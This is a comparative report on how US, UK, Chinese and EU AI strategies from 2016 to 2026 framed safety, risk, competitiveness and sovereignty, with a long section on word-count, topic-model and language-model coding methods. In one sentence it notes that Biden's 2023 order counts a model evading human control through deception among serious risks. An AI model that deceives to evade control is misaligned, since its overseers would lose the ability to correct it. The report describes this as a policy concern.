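# Safety, Risk, Competitiveness and Sovereignty in Successive AI Strategies of the US, UK, China and EU, 2016–2026

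## The documents, their vocabulary and what counts as follow-through

A national AI strategy is a government's official statement of its aims for artificial intelligence. The United States published an early one in October 2016, and the United Kingdom, China and the European Union had all published theirs within two years. Each has since replaced or supplemented its first document several times, and the vocabulary has changed. Companies, officials and foreign governments use these documents to anticipate new rules, so it is useful to know how often the rules have matched the wording.

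Two American executive orders published in the Federal Register differ sharply in wording. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It sets eight principles for federal agencies, the first of which begins "Artificial Intelligence must be safe and secure." Its opening paragraph lists possible harms, from fraud and discrimination to lost jobs and threats to national security. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 January 2025. Its policy section is a single sentence that commits the country to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance." The word "safe" occurs only once in Trump's order, in the title of Biden's, and the word "risk" does not occur.

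The two presidents shared more aims than those sentences suggest. Biden also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and his second principle covered competition and attracting foreign talent. Trump kept national security among his goals. But they ordered these aims differently and saw different obstacles to them, unmanaged risk for Biden and existing policy for Trump.

### Why governments write strategies

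These documents have no standard form. In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, using sources that included a State Council plan, the summary of a White House summit, an expert report and a speech by President Emmanuel Macron. They call the genre a "hybrid of policy and discourse" because a government may use one text to fund research, list its existing rules and describe the society it hopes to build. This report also uses the term "national AI strategy" broadly, for executive orders, white papers and action plans that serve these purposes, and for their EU equivalents.

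Coordination is the most practical motive. Trump's January 2025 order gave three of his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan with other White House offices and agency heads. The European Commission's coordinated plan of December 2018 called on every member state to have a national strategy by mid-2019. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) reports that the member states missed that deadline, though many started writing one.

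Governments also write for investors and rivals. Bareis and Katzenbach use an idea from the sociology of expectations, that a confident public promise attracts and legitimizes investment and then starts to look like a necessity. All four countries in their study used international competition to make AI seem unavoidable. A government that has read a competitor's plan has a reason to publish its own.

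Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 European strategies, observed three drafting committees over six months and interviewed three people. They concluded that drafters deliberately used emotional language, setting fear against hope, and wrote for the public as well as officials. Three interviews are weak evidence of drafters' intentions, though the committee observations help. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure what readers felt, so whether a strategy reassures anyone remains open.

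### Who writes them and what legal force they have

In the United States the usual instrument is the executive order. An order has the force of law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). Typically an official in an agency or the White House writes the first draft. The Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies, often for three rounds of comments, and Justice Department lawyers check its legality. The president seldom helps with the wording.

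A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. He did so through a general order, number 14148, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and signed his own AI order three days later. Official accounts tend to conflate the two Trump orders. The OECD's policy database (2026) dates the AI order to 20 January and credits it with the revocation. Trump also attributed the revocation to the AI order in a later order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

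A British white paper has no legal force. UK Parliament's *White Papers* defines it as a document containing proposals for future legislation, and it sometimes includes a draft bill. Civil servants write it with ministers and the Cabinet approves it, according to the politics.co.uk guide *White Paper*, which adds that some white papers never lead to a law. A minister then lays it before Parliament as a Command Paper. The National Archives' *Types of parliamentary paper* puts major strategy documents in the same series, so a British AI strategy and a British AI white paper have much the same legal standing, and neither obliges a company to do anything.

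The EU sets out its AI strategy mainly in communications, documents that the European Commission, the EU's executive, sends to the Council of Ministers and the Parliament. The EU treaties do not mention communications as a legal instrument, and EU Monitor's guide *Communication* describes the interpretations in them as non-binding. The Commission has used them to propose AI policy, although the same guide says it never uses them to propose policy. The 2018 communication *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* launched a "European initiative" with three aims, including an ethical and legal framework. A Commission white paper is meant to start a debate that ends in political consensus, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

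Lawyers class communications as soft law, meaning rules of conduct that are not formally binding but can still have effects. For example, Coman-Kund and Andone (2019) explain in *Lawmaking in Multi-level Settings* that companies may legitimately rely on criteria the Commission has published in a competition notice, and that national courts must take some soft law into account when they interpret binding rules. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the content of an act, whatever its label. The AI Act, by contrast, is a regulation, which the treaty wording reproduced in Mannheim University Library's *Official EU Documents* defines as binding in its entirety and directly applicable in every member state.

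China's central documents come from the State Council, the country's cabinet. Horsley, in *China's central government seeks to rein in regulatory documents*, distinguishes legislative documents from all others. Legislative documents are laws passed by the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, State Council regulations, and rules issued by ministries and local governments. The others, including a vast number of notices and circulars, fall outside the Legislation Law, yet officials and citizens treat many of them as generally binding. Since 2018 the State Council has required legality checks on these other documents, and people can ask a court to review one when they challenge a decision based on it.

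The big AI plans belong to this second family. The State Council issued its 2017 development plan through a notice, a type of document that the Washington think tank CSIS describes as a policy directive to all levels of government. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) is an "opinion" addressed to provincial governments and central ministries. The Communist Party's document rules, the General Office of the CCP Central Committee's *中国共产党机关公文处理条例* (1996), define an opinion as a document for giving views on important questions and ways of handling them. The authorities publish regulations by order, according to the Chinese text of the CECC's *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*. Officials are therefore expected to act on an opinion, while a company usually has to wait for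 a ministry's rule to learn what it must do.

The table lists the main documents from 2016 to 2025, by month of signature or publication. It leaves out statutes and most sector plans. Most of the Chinese entries follow zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of forty documents.

| Year | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence (Oct) | | | |
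| 2017 | | | | New Generation AI Development Plan (Jul); Three-Year Action Plan (Dec) |
| 2018 | | AI Sector Deal (Apr) | Artificial Intelligence for Europe (Apr); Coordinated Plan (Dec) | |
| 2019 | Executive Order 13859 (Feb) | | | New Generation AI Governance Principles (Jun) |
| 2020 | | | White Paper on AI (Feb) | |
| 2021 | | National AI Strategy (Sep) | Coordinated Plan, revised (Apr) | |
| 2022 | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (Oct) | | | |
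| 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (Oct) | A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation (Mar) | | Global AI Governance Initiative (Oct) |
| 2024 | | | | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (Sep) |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14179 (Jan); America's AI Action Plan (Jul); Executive Order 14365 (Dec) | AI Opportunities Action Plan (Jan) | AI Continent Action Plan (Apr); Apply AI Strategy (Oct) | Global AI Governance Action Plan (Jul); "AI Plus" opinions (Aug); AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (Sep) |

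China has kept up its series since, with version 3.0 of the safety framework in September 2026.

### Four frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that emphasizes a particular problem, cause and remedy. Safety, risk, competitiveness and sovereignty are the four frames that account for most of the change across these documents.

In the safety frame, AI can harm people through failure, misuse or loss of control, so somebody has to check it. In a typical phrase, Biden's order states that agencies need ways to "mitigate risks from these systems before they are put to use." In the security frame, the harm comes from hostile actors, crime or war, and the same order refers to "national security dangers." The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains the difference through air travel, where aviation safety deals with planes that may be faulty and airport security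 deals with people who may attack them.

Someone worried about faulty systems will want to test them, while someone worried about attackers will want to keep attackers from getting them. In the week the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, the Center, an American advocacy group, wrote that it feared attention to misuse would crowd out attention to malfunction. It compared this to a regulator who ignores the aeroplane and asks only who the pilot is. Researchers use "securitisation" for the stronger process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures.

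A single definition can cover both safety and security. Biden's order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk, and gives three examples. Two involve an attacker, who could use the model to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons without being an expert, or to carry out powerful cyber operations. The third is a model that evades human control through deception, which does not require an attacker.

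The competitiveness frame presents AI as a source of growth or a national lead that rules may slow down. Trump's January 2025 order, for example, refers to "barriers to American AI innovation," a phrase that treats regulation as the problem and removing it as the remedy.

In the sovereignty frame, AI is a capacity that a state must control itself so as not to depend on others. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Macron called "technological sovereignty" a strategic imperative, as Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, recount. They sort the uses of the word with four categories from the political scientist Stephen Krasner:

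- Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. For AI this mostly means data, and the idea goes back to a Chinese white paper on the internet from 2010.
- Domestic sovereignty is the state's effective authority inside its own territory.
- Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outsiders from that authority. Fear of relying on American or Chinese language models belongs here.
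- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which governments now seek through AI alliances.

The sovereignty frame draws mainly on the first and third of these. It is easy to confuse with competitiveness, since both can justify a new data centre. The two differ when a foreign supplier offers the same computing power for less. A government should accept the offer on competitiveness grounds but hesitate on sovereignty grounds. Yew and colleagues note that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, models and "AI factories", so a government can announce sovereignty while still depending on a foreign firm's chips.

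### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, as *Sicherheit* does in German. Translators into English therefore have to choose between the two, largely by context and habit. The English titles in the zh-ai-community index use "safety" for the September 2024 framework on AI *anquan*, but "security" for the February 2024 requirements for generative AI services and the 2025 measures on facial recognition. Some translators avoid the choice by writing "safety/security" or leaving the word as *anquan*.

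An English reader could conclude from the two 2024 documents that China moved from a security frame to a safety frame within seven months, although both use the same Chinese word, *anquan*. The surrounding text is a better guide to the meaning than the English translation. A passage on hackers, foreign interference or forbidden content suggests security, and one on unreliable outputs or loss of control suggests safety. Some passages will stay ambiguous, and for those it is more honest to leave *anquan* untranslated than to choose one meaning. Counts of "safety" in translated documents need the same caution because they partly reflect translators' choices.

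### What counts as follow-through

From here on, regulatory follow-through means that a stated aim led to a binding instrument (a law or rule that creates enforceable duties) that took effect and stayed in force. Biden's order met only part of this definition. It instructed federal agencies and used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from the developers of the most powerful models, but Trump revoked it after less than fifteen months. A law with a distant start date does not yet qualify, because it binds nobody until that date.

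If a strategy promises to remove obstacles, repealing or delaying a rule counts as follow-through, provided the change has legal effect. Otherwise the definition would favour governments that prefer regulation. Trump's 2025 order told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order. Whether they did so is as fair a test of follow-through as whether the EU passed the law it had announced.

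Voluntary arrangements are a separate category that includes guidance, ethical principles, technical frameworks and company promises to governments. The AI Risk Management Framework, which Biden's order cites, is an American example. Companies may adopt it, and nobody can fine them merely for ignoring it. Such arrangements can change behaviour, and some later become law, but until then a company can drop out with few legal consequences.

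Spending also needs its own column, because a government that builds a public supercomputer may have fully kept its promise on sovereignty without writing any rules. Counting the supercomputer as regulatory follow-through would confuse subsidies with regulation, and leaving it out would record a kept promise as broken.

Chinese regulatory documents and EU soft law are hard to classify as binding or voluntary. They can be sorted by whether a regulator or court can enforce a specific duty against someone who disregards the text. By that standard, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI are binding because they are ministry rules. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions are not binding, and neither are the two scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law from 2024 that appear in the same index.

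The hardest part of the definition to apply is "led to", because a law that comes after a strategy may owe more to a scandal, an election or a court ruling, and the dates alone cannot show which mattered more. Researchers use "decoupling" for a lasting gap between what an organisation says and what it does, so a bill that is one year late does not yet qualify.

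## How a change in official language is measured

Testing whether regulation followed a change in wording first requires showing that the wording changed. The simplest way is to count words. Other methods weight the words, sort passages into topics, map which words appear together, or have a person or a language model classify every passage. These methods capture more than a count does, but they depend on more decisions by the researcher.

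### Counting and weighting words

A term rate is the number of times a word occurs per 10,000 words of text. To calculate it, a researcher extracts the text, removes page numbers and headers, and decides which related words to count, for example whether "safe" counts towards "safety".

In an invented example, a government's first strategy has 20,000 words and contains "safety" 40 times. Its replacement has 25,000 words and contains "safety" 20 times. The rate falls by 60 per cent, from 20 to 8 per 10,000 words. The raw count falls by only 50 per cent because it doesn't adjust for the second text being longer.

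The usual check on such a gap is a test of proportions. It compares the gap with the variation to expect if both sets of drafters had used the word at the same underlying rate. Write p₁ and p₂ for the word's share of each text, n₁ and n₂ for the lengths, and p for its share of the two texts together (60 in 45,000):

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)] = 0.0012 / 0.000346 ≈ 3.5

Researchers conventionally treat a z above about 2 as significant. Chance alone would produce a z of 3.5 or more, in either direction, about once in 2,000 comparisons.

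That figure is too high because the test treats the 45,000 words as separate draws. A drafter who starts a paragraph on safety will probably use the word several times. Suppose that in the invented texts "safety" always came in groups of four. The drafters then made 10 separate decisions to write about safety in the first strategy and 5 in the second, and the same formula gives a z of about 1.7, which is not significant. In general, groups of m divide z by the square root of m. A safer procedure is to cut both texts into blocks of, say, 1,000 words, which keeps most clusters whole, then shuffle the blocks between the two documents thousands of times and see how often the shuffled gap is as large as the real one.

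No test can correct a count that measures the wrong thing. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) notes that anyone can replicate a keyword count, but it typically sacrifices validity, meaning how well the number tracks the concept. For example, a sentence that promises to abolish safety rules adds as much to the count as one that promises to write them.

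Term frequency–inverse document frequency, or tf-idf, picks out the words that distinguish one document from others. In the basic version, a word's score is the number of times it occurs in a document multiplied by ln(N/d), where N is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the word. A word found in every document scores zero, since ln 1 = 0.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, applied tf-idf to 91 policies, nearly all American, that they had sorted into five areas such as antitrust and national security. They scored single words and two-word phrases, dropping any found in only one document or in more than 95 per cent of them. For each area, they subtracted a term's average score outside the area from its average score inside. A term also had to appear in at least 30 per cent of the area's documents, so that one unusual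 bill could not supply the keywords.

Tf-idf gives zero weight to a word that every strategy uses, even if one government uses it ten times as often as another. It is therefore better at detecting the arrival of a new word, such as "sovereignty", than the slow decline of an old one.

### Topic models

Topic models don't require researchers to choose keywords in advance. The older kind, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. It ignores word order and searches for the topics and mixtures that best account for the words in the texts.

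BERTopic, a newer kind of topic model, first uses a pretrained language model to convert each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A second program compresses the lists to a few dimensions, and a third groups passages whose compressed lists are close. A version of tf-idf then finds the words that best label each group. Two passages about dangerous models can therefore end up in the same group without sharing a keyword.

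Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, tried both LDA and BERTopic on the EU's AI Act, the 2019 ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group and a UNESCO recommendation. A legal researcher on the team had coded the Act and the guidelines by hand, finding 59 themes in the Act and 52 in the guidelines. The researchers compared the models' topics with this coding and judged BERTopic's to be more accurate and readable than LDA's. They then ran BERTopic on eight EU documents and got 227 clusters, about 14 per cent of which were too incoherent to interpret. Two of the researchers named the rest separately and then agreed on a final list of 100 themes.

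The results of a topic model depend partly on the researcher's choices. Carvão and colleagues fixed the number of topics at ten per policy area to make the areas comparable, and a different number would have produced different topics. A topic's share of a text also doesn't show the government's attitude toward that topic, because a passage demanding safety tests and one complaining about them will probably be grouped together.

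### Semantic networks

A semantic network records which words occur near each other, which helps with a word like "safety" whose meaning depends on its neighbours. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, built separate networks for the EU, the United States and China from official texts of 2023 to 2025. They first joined fixed phrases such as "high risk" into single units. Because Chinese is written without spaces, they split the Chinese texts into words with a segmentation program and a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms. They then recorded which terms appeared together within a sliding window of 15 units.

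Frequent words share windows by accident. To allow for this, Guo and Zhang used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The result ranges from −1 for words that never occur together to 1 for words that always do, with 0 for words that occur independently.

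A second invented example has 10,000 windows, of which 200 contain "safety", 100 contain "health" and 40 contain both. If the words were unrelated, about 2 windows would contain both (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01), so the count of 40 is 20 times what chance would produce. The numerator of the formula is ln 20, or 3.00, and the denominator is −ln 0.004, or 5.52. The NPMI is therefore about 0.54, a strong association.

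Guo and Zhang deleted the weak links and measured each word's centrality. Degree centrality is the share of other words to which a word is linked, and eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words. As an exception, they kept the links of a few protected words, including "AI" and "safety", wherever the raw count was high enough. The presence of "safety" in a network therefore depends partly on their choice to protect it.

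NPMI also exaggerates the importance of rare words. In the American texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "robustness", with a score of 0.38. But "robustness" appeared in only 15 windows, and a single use produces that many when a 15-unit window moves one unit at a time. The published counts imply only about 2,000 windows for the whole American corpus, against about 7,400 for the EU's. Guo and Zhang contrast a European idea of safety tied to health with an American one tied to engineering. They have very little evidence for the American link, whereas the European one rests on 715 shared windows.

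### Reading for frames and responsibility

Close reading captures attitude, which word counts and clusters miss. The researcher writes a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases, and two or more people apply it separately to the same passages. To identify frames, coders note the problem, cause and remedy in each passage, and more than one frame may apply. Several of the 24 experts Carvão and colleagues interviewed said that safety, national security and civil rights often overlap in practice, and the team let each policy score in more than one area.

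Responsibility has to be assessed separately, by identifying who has to act and how firmly the text binds them. "Developers must report test results" places a duty on a named actor. "Developers are encouraged to report" names the same actor but imposes no duty, and "risks should be managed" doesn't name an actor. The reporting duty in Biden's order fell on developers, whereas the duties in Trump's January 2025 order fell on officials. Counting how often "risk" or "safety" appears would not show that difference.

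Some researchers prefer to do all of this by hand. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) considered topic modelling but instead coded the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union on four dimensions. One dimension records whether a strategy deals with immediate safety, structural safety or hardly any safety. The paper warns that strategies often contain visionary language that goes beyond what a government can soon carry out.

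Coders disagree about how to classify text, so a careful study reports how much they disagree. The common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Nakamura and colleagues, three PhD students in politics, each coded 100 texts for 14 published tasks in political science. Their alpha was 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning and slightly below zero for spotting emotive rhetoric. One task, deciding whether United Nations texts treated climate change as a security matter, was close to the subject here. Two coders agreed on 87 per cent of these texts on average, yet alpha was only 0.43. Few texts qualified, and people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time even if they disagree on the hard cases.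 Clearer instructions help a good deal. When the three rewrote the codebook for one weak task, adding explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

### Language models as coders

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, the same 14 tasks and codebooks as three human coders. On the seven tasks where the people agreed best, alpha averaged 0.61 among the people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models for every model except the oldest. On the other seven, alpha was 0.28 among the people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models. The texts that were difficult for people were also difficult for the models. The three coders had no training or trial round, so a practised team might have done better than the models. Still, the result makes it hard to justify hand coding for its own sake. Researchers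 can also find ambiguous passages easily by running several models and reading the passages on which they disagree.

*Unmitigated?* (2026) found a similar result in company reports, using a model to judge whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and people, and 0.43 to 0.72 between one person and another.

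Language models have a weaker record on government AI documents. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), by Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani of Japan's AI Safety Institute, reports a test in which five models compared the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other documents, including Biden's order and Trump's 2025 action plan. Each model rated the similarity of the two documents from 0 to 5 for each of 15 kinds of safety activity, a harder task than detecting whether an activity is mentioned. Three experts also rated the comparisons with the two American documents. The experts were generally within about a point of each other, but the models' ratings were on average one to two points away from theirs, a large error on a 0-to-5 scale. Scores varied more between models than between experts.

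The setup accounts for some of the gap. The prompts had no detailed scoring guide or worked examples, and none of the five models was a leading commercial one. The comparison could also make the models look better than they are, because the experts scored from summaries and extracts that models had produced and so did not see any passage a model had missed.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have coded documents on a much larger scale. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 governance documents. Six documents is a small test for a classification of that size. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which now covers more than 1,000 documents, notes that a systematic validation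 study is still under way.

The classifications allow a finer measure than a count. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used them to score 684 federal documents on each risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out specific measures against it. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3. A count of mentions would not have distinguished these from the documents that mentioned the risk only briefly. The researchers note that even a 3 measures attention on paper, since their collection includes bills that never passed.

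A model can also miss relevant passages. *Wording Matters* (2026) used a system of AI agents to find rules in 694 policies on generative AI in education, then checked 320 of the passages the system found. That check can catch wrong labels but not rules the system missed. Missed passages can make a government appear to have stopped writing about a topic, so anyone making that claim should read at least a few whole documents by hand.

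### What misleads

Different kinds of document use different vocabularies, whatever their authors believe. Golpayegani and colleagues found that EU texts moved from ethics towards enforcement, but the early texts were an expert group's guidelines and recommendations, while the later ones were a statute, official guidance on it and a code of practice. A statute would contain more about enforcement even if policymakers' views had not changed. The researchers connect the early emphasis on ethics to the non-binding status of those documents. The cleanest comparison is between successive documents of the same type, such as two executive orders.

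*Strategic AI Governance* (Tjondronegoro, 2024) compares 14 national strategies, which range from 28 pages for China to 154 for France. Recording only whether a strategy mentions a theme favours the longer ones. Term rates, such as occurrences per 10,000 words, correct for length on average but are erratic in short texts. A word with an underlying rate of 1 per 10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of not appearing in a text of 5,000 words.

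Researchers often check a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) did this with two language models for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean, and stored the original wording beside the English. Back-translation would not catch a doubtful rendering of *anquan*, though, because "safety" and "security" both translate back to the same Chinese word. Keeping the original wording is the better protection. Rates per 10,000 words are also hard to compare between Chinese and English, because the number of words in a Chinese text depends on the program used to split it into words.

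Official texts contain a lot of boilerplate, such as titles, agency names and copied definitions, which is why "safe" appears in Trump's January 2025 order. When the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the counts of "safety" and "security" changed in every later document that used the name. Carvão and colleagues removed standard legal words before their analysis. Titles and names need separate treatment, and the simplest is to report each word's rate with and without them.

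The choice of which document represents a country can matter more than any other choice in the method. Tjondronegoro used a report by a task force under Cédric Villani for France and a paper from the Information and Communications Technology Council for Canada, so he was partly comparing who wrote the documents.

Antoine and Chalmers (2026), in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review), scored the latest flagship strategy of each of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. The texts came from x.Machina, a policy database that they co-founded. The scoring did not rely on keywords, so two countries could score similarly with different vocabularies. From these scores they built two measures. "Governance orientation" is the balance between ethics-and-regulation language and growth-and-innovation language,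 and "functional emphasis" is the weight on growth, innovation, public services and data. Growth and innovation enter both measures, so a government that adds a chapter on growth changes its score on both.

The countries fell into four clusters that did not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models. The United States shared a cluster with Britain, Brazil, Bangladesh and Sweden. China shared one with India and Japan, while France and Germany were in another with Saudi Arabia. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three-model division is a poor guide for anticipating regulation. They may be right, but they compared only strategy texts, and countries with similar strategies can have very different laws.

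The study used the 2025 action plan as its American text. It notes that the legislative recommendations of March 2026, a shorter document with a narrower purpose, would have put the United States elsewhere on the map, even with no change in American policy.

The choice of categories matters in the same way. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six attributes, and Canada came out low on all six. Antoine and Chalmers have a cluster for strategies that engage only lightly with their themes, but they place Canada with France and Germany, among the countries that give weight to ethics and regulation.

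## 2016–2019: The first strategies and the language of leadership

All four governments mentioned safety in their first AI strategies, but none placed a safety duty on companies. They also meant different things by safety. American officials meant engineering that does not fail, British officials mostly meant the ethical use of data, the European Commission meant product safety, and China's State Council meant both reliable systems and public order. All four wanted to lead in AI, or at least not to fall behind.

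### Safety in the first documents

In October 2016, during Barack Obama's last months as president, the White House published two companion reports. One of them, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the technology and the policy questions it raised. The report advised regulators to weigh the risks that AI might reduce against those it might add, and to check whether existing rules, such as those for cars and aircraft, already covered the problem. If rules slowed useful products, regulators should look for ways to lower the barriers without harming safety. American AI policy therefore treated regulation as a possible barrier to innovation before Donald Trump took office. The report also said that long-term worries about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy.

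The other report, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), set priorities for federally funded research. The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies concerns safety and security, and it gives four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe: designers cannot test every situation a system will meet, a system that keeps learning after release may become unpredictable, programmers may fail to translate their goals into instructions, and users vary in how they respond to a system.

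These problems can all arise without an attacker, so the strategy belongs mainly to the safety frame, though a separate passage covers cyberattacks. It called for more research on five topics: explaining a system's results, earning users' trust, testing, resisting attacks, and long-term safety and "value-alignment", meaning that a system's aims match those of people. The plan placed no obligations on companies.

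China's State Council issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan pairs each stage of technical progress with a stage of rule-making. *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (Hine and Floridi, 2022) traces the start of serious Chinese effort in AI to 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

| By | Technology | Rules |
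|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Join the first rank of AI countries | Ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | Achieve major breakthroughs | First set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms; capacity to assess and control AI *anquan* |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | A fuller system of laws, regulations and ethical norms |

China was the only government to set dates for AI laws in its first strategy. But the State Council's plan calls for laws and norms that *promote* AI development, so the dates don't show that the Council saw law mainly as a way to restrain AI.

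The plan uses *anquan* both for dangers that AI creates and for dangers that AI can help prevent. The State Council wanted AI's development to be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, and planned a system of supervision and assessment. Bareis and Katzenbach quote a passage on the second use, which describes AI that gives early warning of threats to infrastructure and public order, detects changes in group psychology and helps to maintain social stability. A count of *anquan* would combine the two uses. Hine and Floridi also point to a tension between the plan's call for "disruptive breakthroughs" and its concern for stability, although the plan was referring to technological disruption.

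Britain's industrial strategy white paper of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "grand challenges" for the economy. It treated safety mainly as an area of national leadership, with the government intending to lead the world in the safe and ethical use of data and to set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise it. The AI Sector Deal of April 2018, an agreement with industry worth up to £950 million, covered research, skills and infrastructure. Neither document proposed a general law on AI.

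The European Commission published its communication on AI in the same week as the Sector Deal. One of its three aims was an ethical and legal framework based on the EU's values and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission promised ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and, by mid-2019, guidance on product liability and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules. It did not promise an AI law. The communication also addressed competitiveness, citing figures for American research spending and China's goal of global leadership by 2030.

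Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 February 2019. One of its principles is to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", which treats safety as a quality of the testing and the barriers as the problem. The order also refers to public trust, privacy, civil liberties and "American values". Like Trump's 2025 order, it placed its duties on officials. Its main directives told agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, widen access to data and computing, lead on technical standards and train workers.

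### The Mattis memo and fear of China's plan

For most of Trump's first two years the White House saw little need for a strategy. Hine and Floridi quote the view within the administration that "there is no need for an AI moon-shot" and that the technology would flourish if government interfered as little as possible. In May 2018 the White House held a summit with industry and promised in its summary to remove "overly burdensome" regulations.

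About three weeks later the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent Trump a memo urging him to create a national AI strategy. According to a New York Times report that Hine and Floridi cite, he warned that China and other countries had ambitious plans and that America was falling behind. Trump signed his order about eight months after the memo. The Pentagon published the summary of its AI strategy the next day, warning that adversaries and competitors were working "aggressively" to shape the technology in their own interests. Hine and Floridi find themes of the Pentagon strategy in the order but say direct causation is difficult to establish.

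The memo may explain the timing of the order, but it cannot be the origin of the leadership language. The summary of the May summit had already promised that America would remain the global leader in AI, and the 2016 research plan aimed to "enable the United States to remain a world leader in AI". Mattis may have added urgency and a reason to think that the lead was at risk.

The order also does not name China, and fear of China is less visible in it than the story of the memo would suggest. A White House release of the same year referred to "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries", which Hine and Floridi take to mean mainly China, since the administration was imposing sanctions on Chinese AI companies. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress in 2018, described AI competition as a contest of values and named China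 as the opponent. Hine and Floridi found no such statement in Trump's documents.

### One research plan in three editions

Successive administrations revised the research plan without changing its purpose, so its editions are easier to compare than the other American documents. The 2016 edition came out under Obama, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) under Trump, and the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) under Biden.

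| Edition | Strategies | What was new | Aim of the safety strategy, in summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 | | Assurance, before widespread use, that systems will operate safely and securely |
| 2019 | 8 | Partnerships with companies, universities and allies | Knowledge of how to design reliable, dependable, safe and trustworthy systems |
| 2023 | 9 | International collaboration on research | The same, plus research on testing systems and protecting them from cyberattacks and data flaws |

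No edition of the plan dropped a strategy. Before the 2019 revision, the government requested comments on the 2016 plan and received nearly 50, and no commenter asked it to remove a strategy.

The 2019 summary of the safety strategy is weaker than the 2016 one, which began with the condition "Before AI systems are in widespread use, assurance is needed". The 2019 version dropped that condition and the requirement that systems operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner", leaving only a research aim. The first strategy's summary, a sentence about remaining a world leader, is the only one of the seven whose wording did not change.

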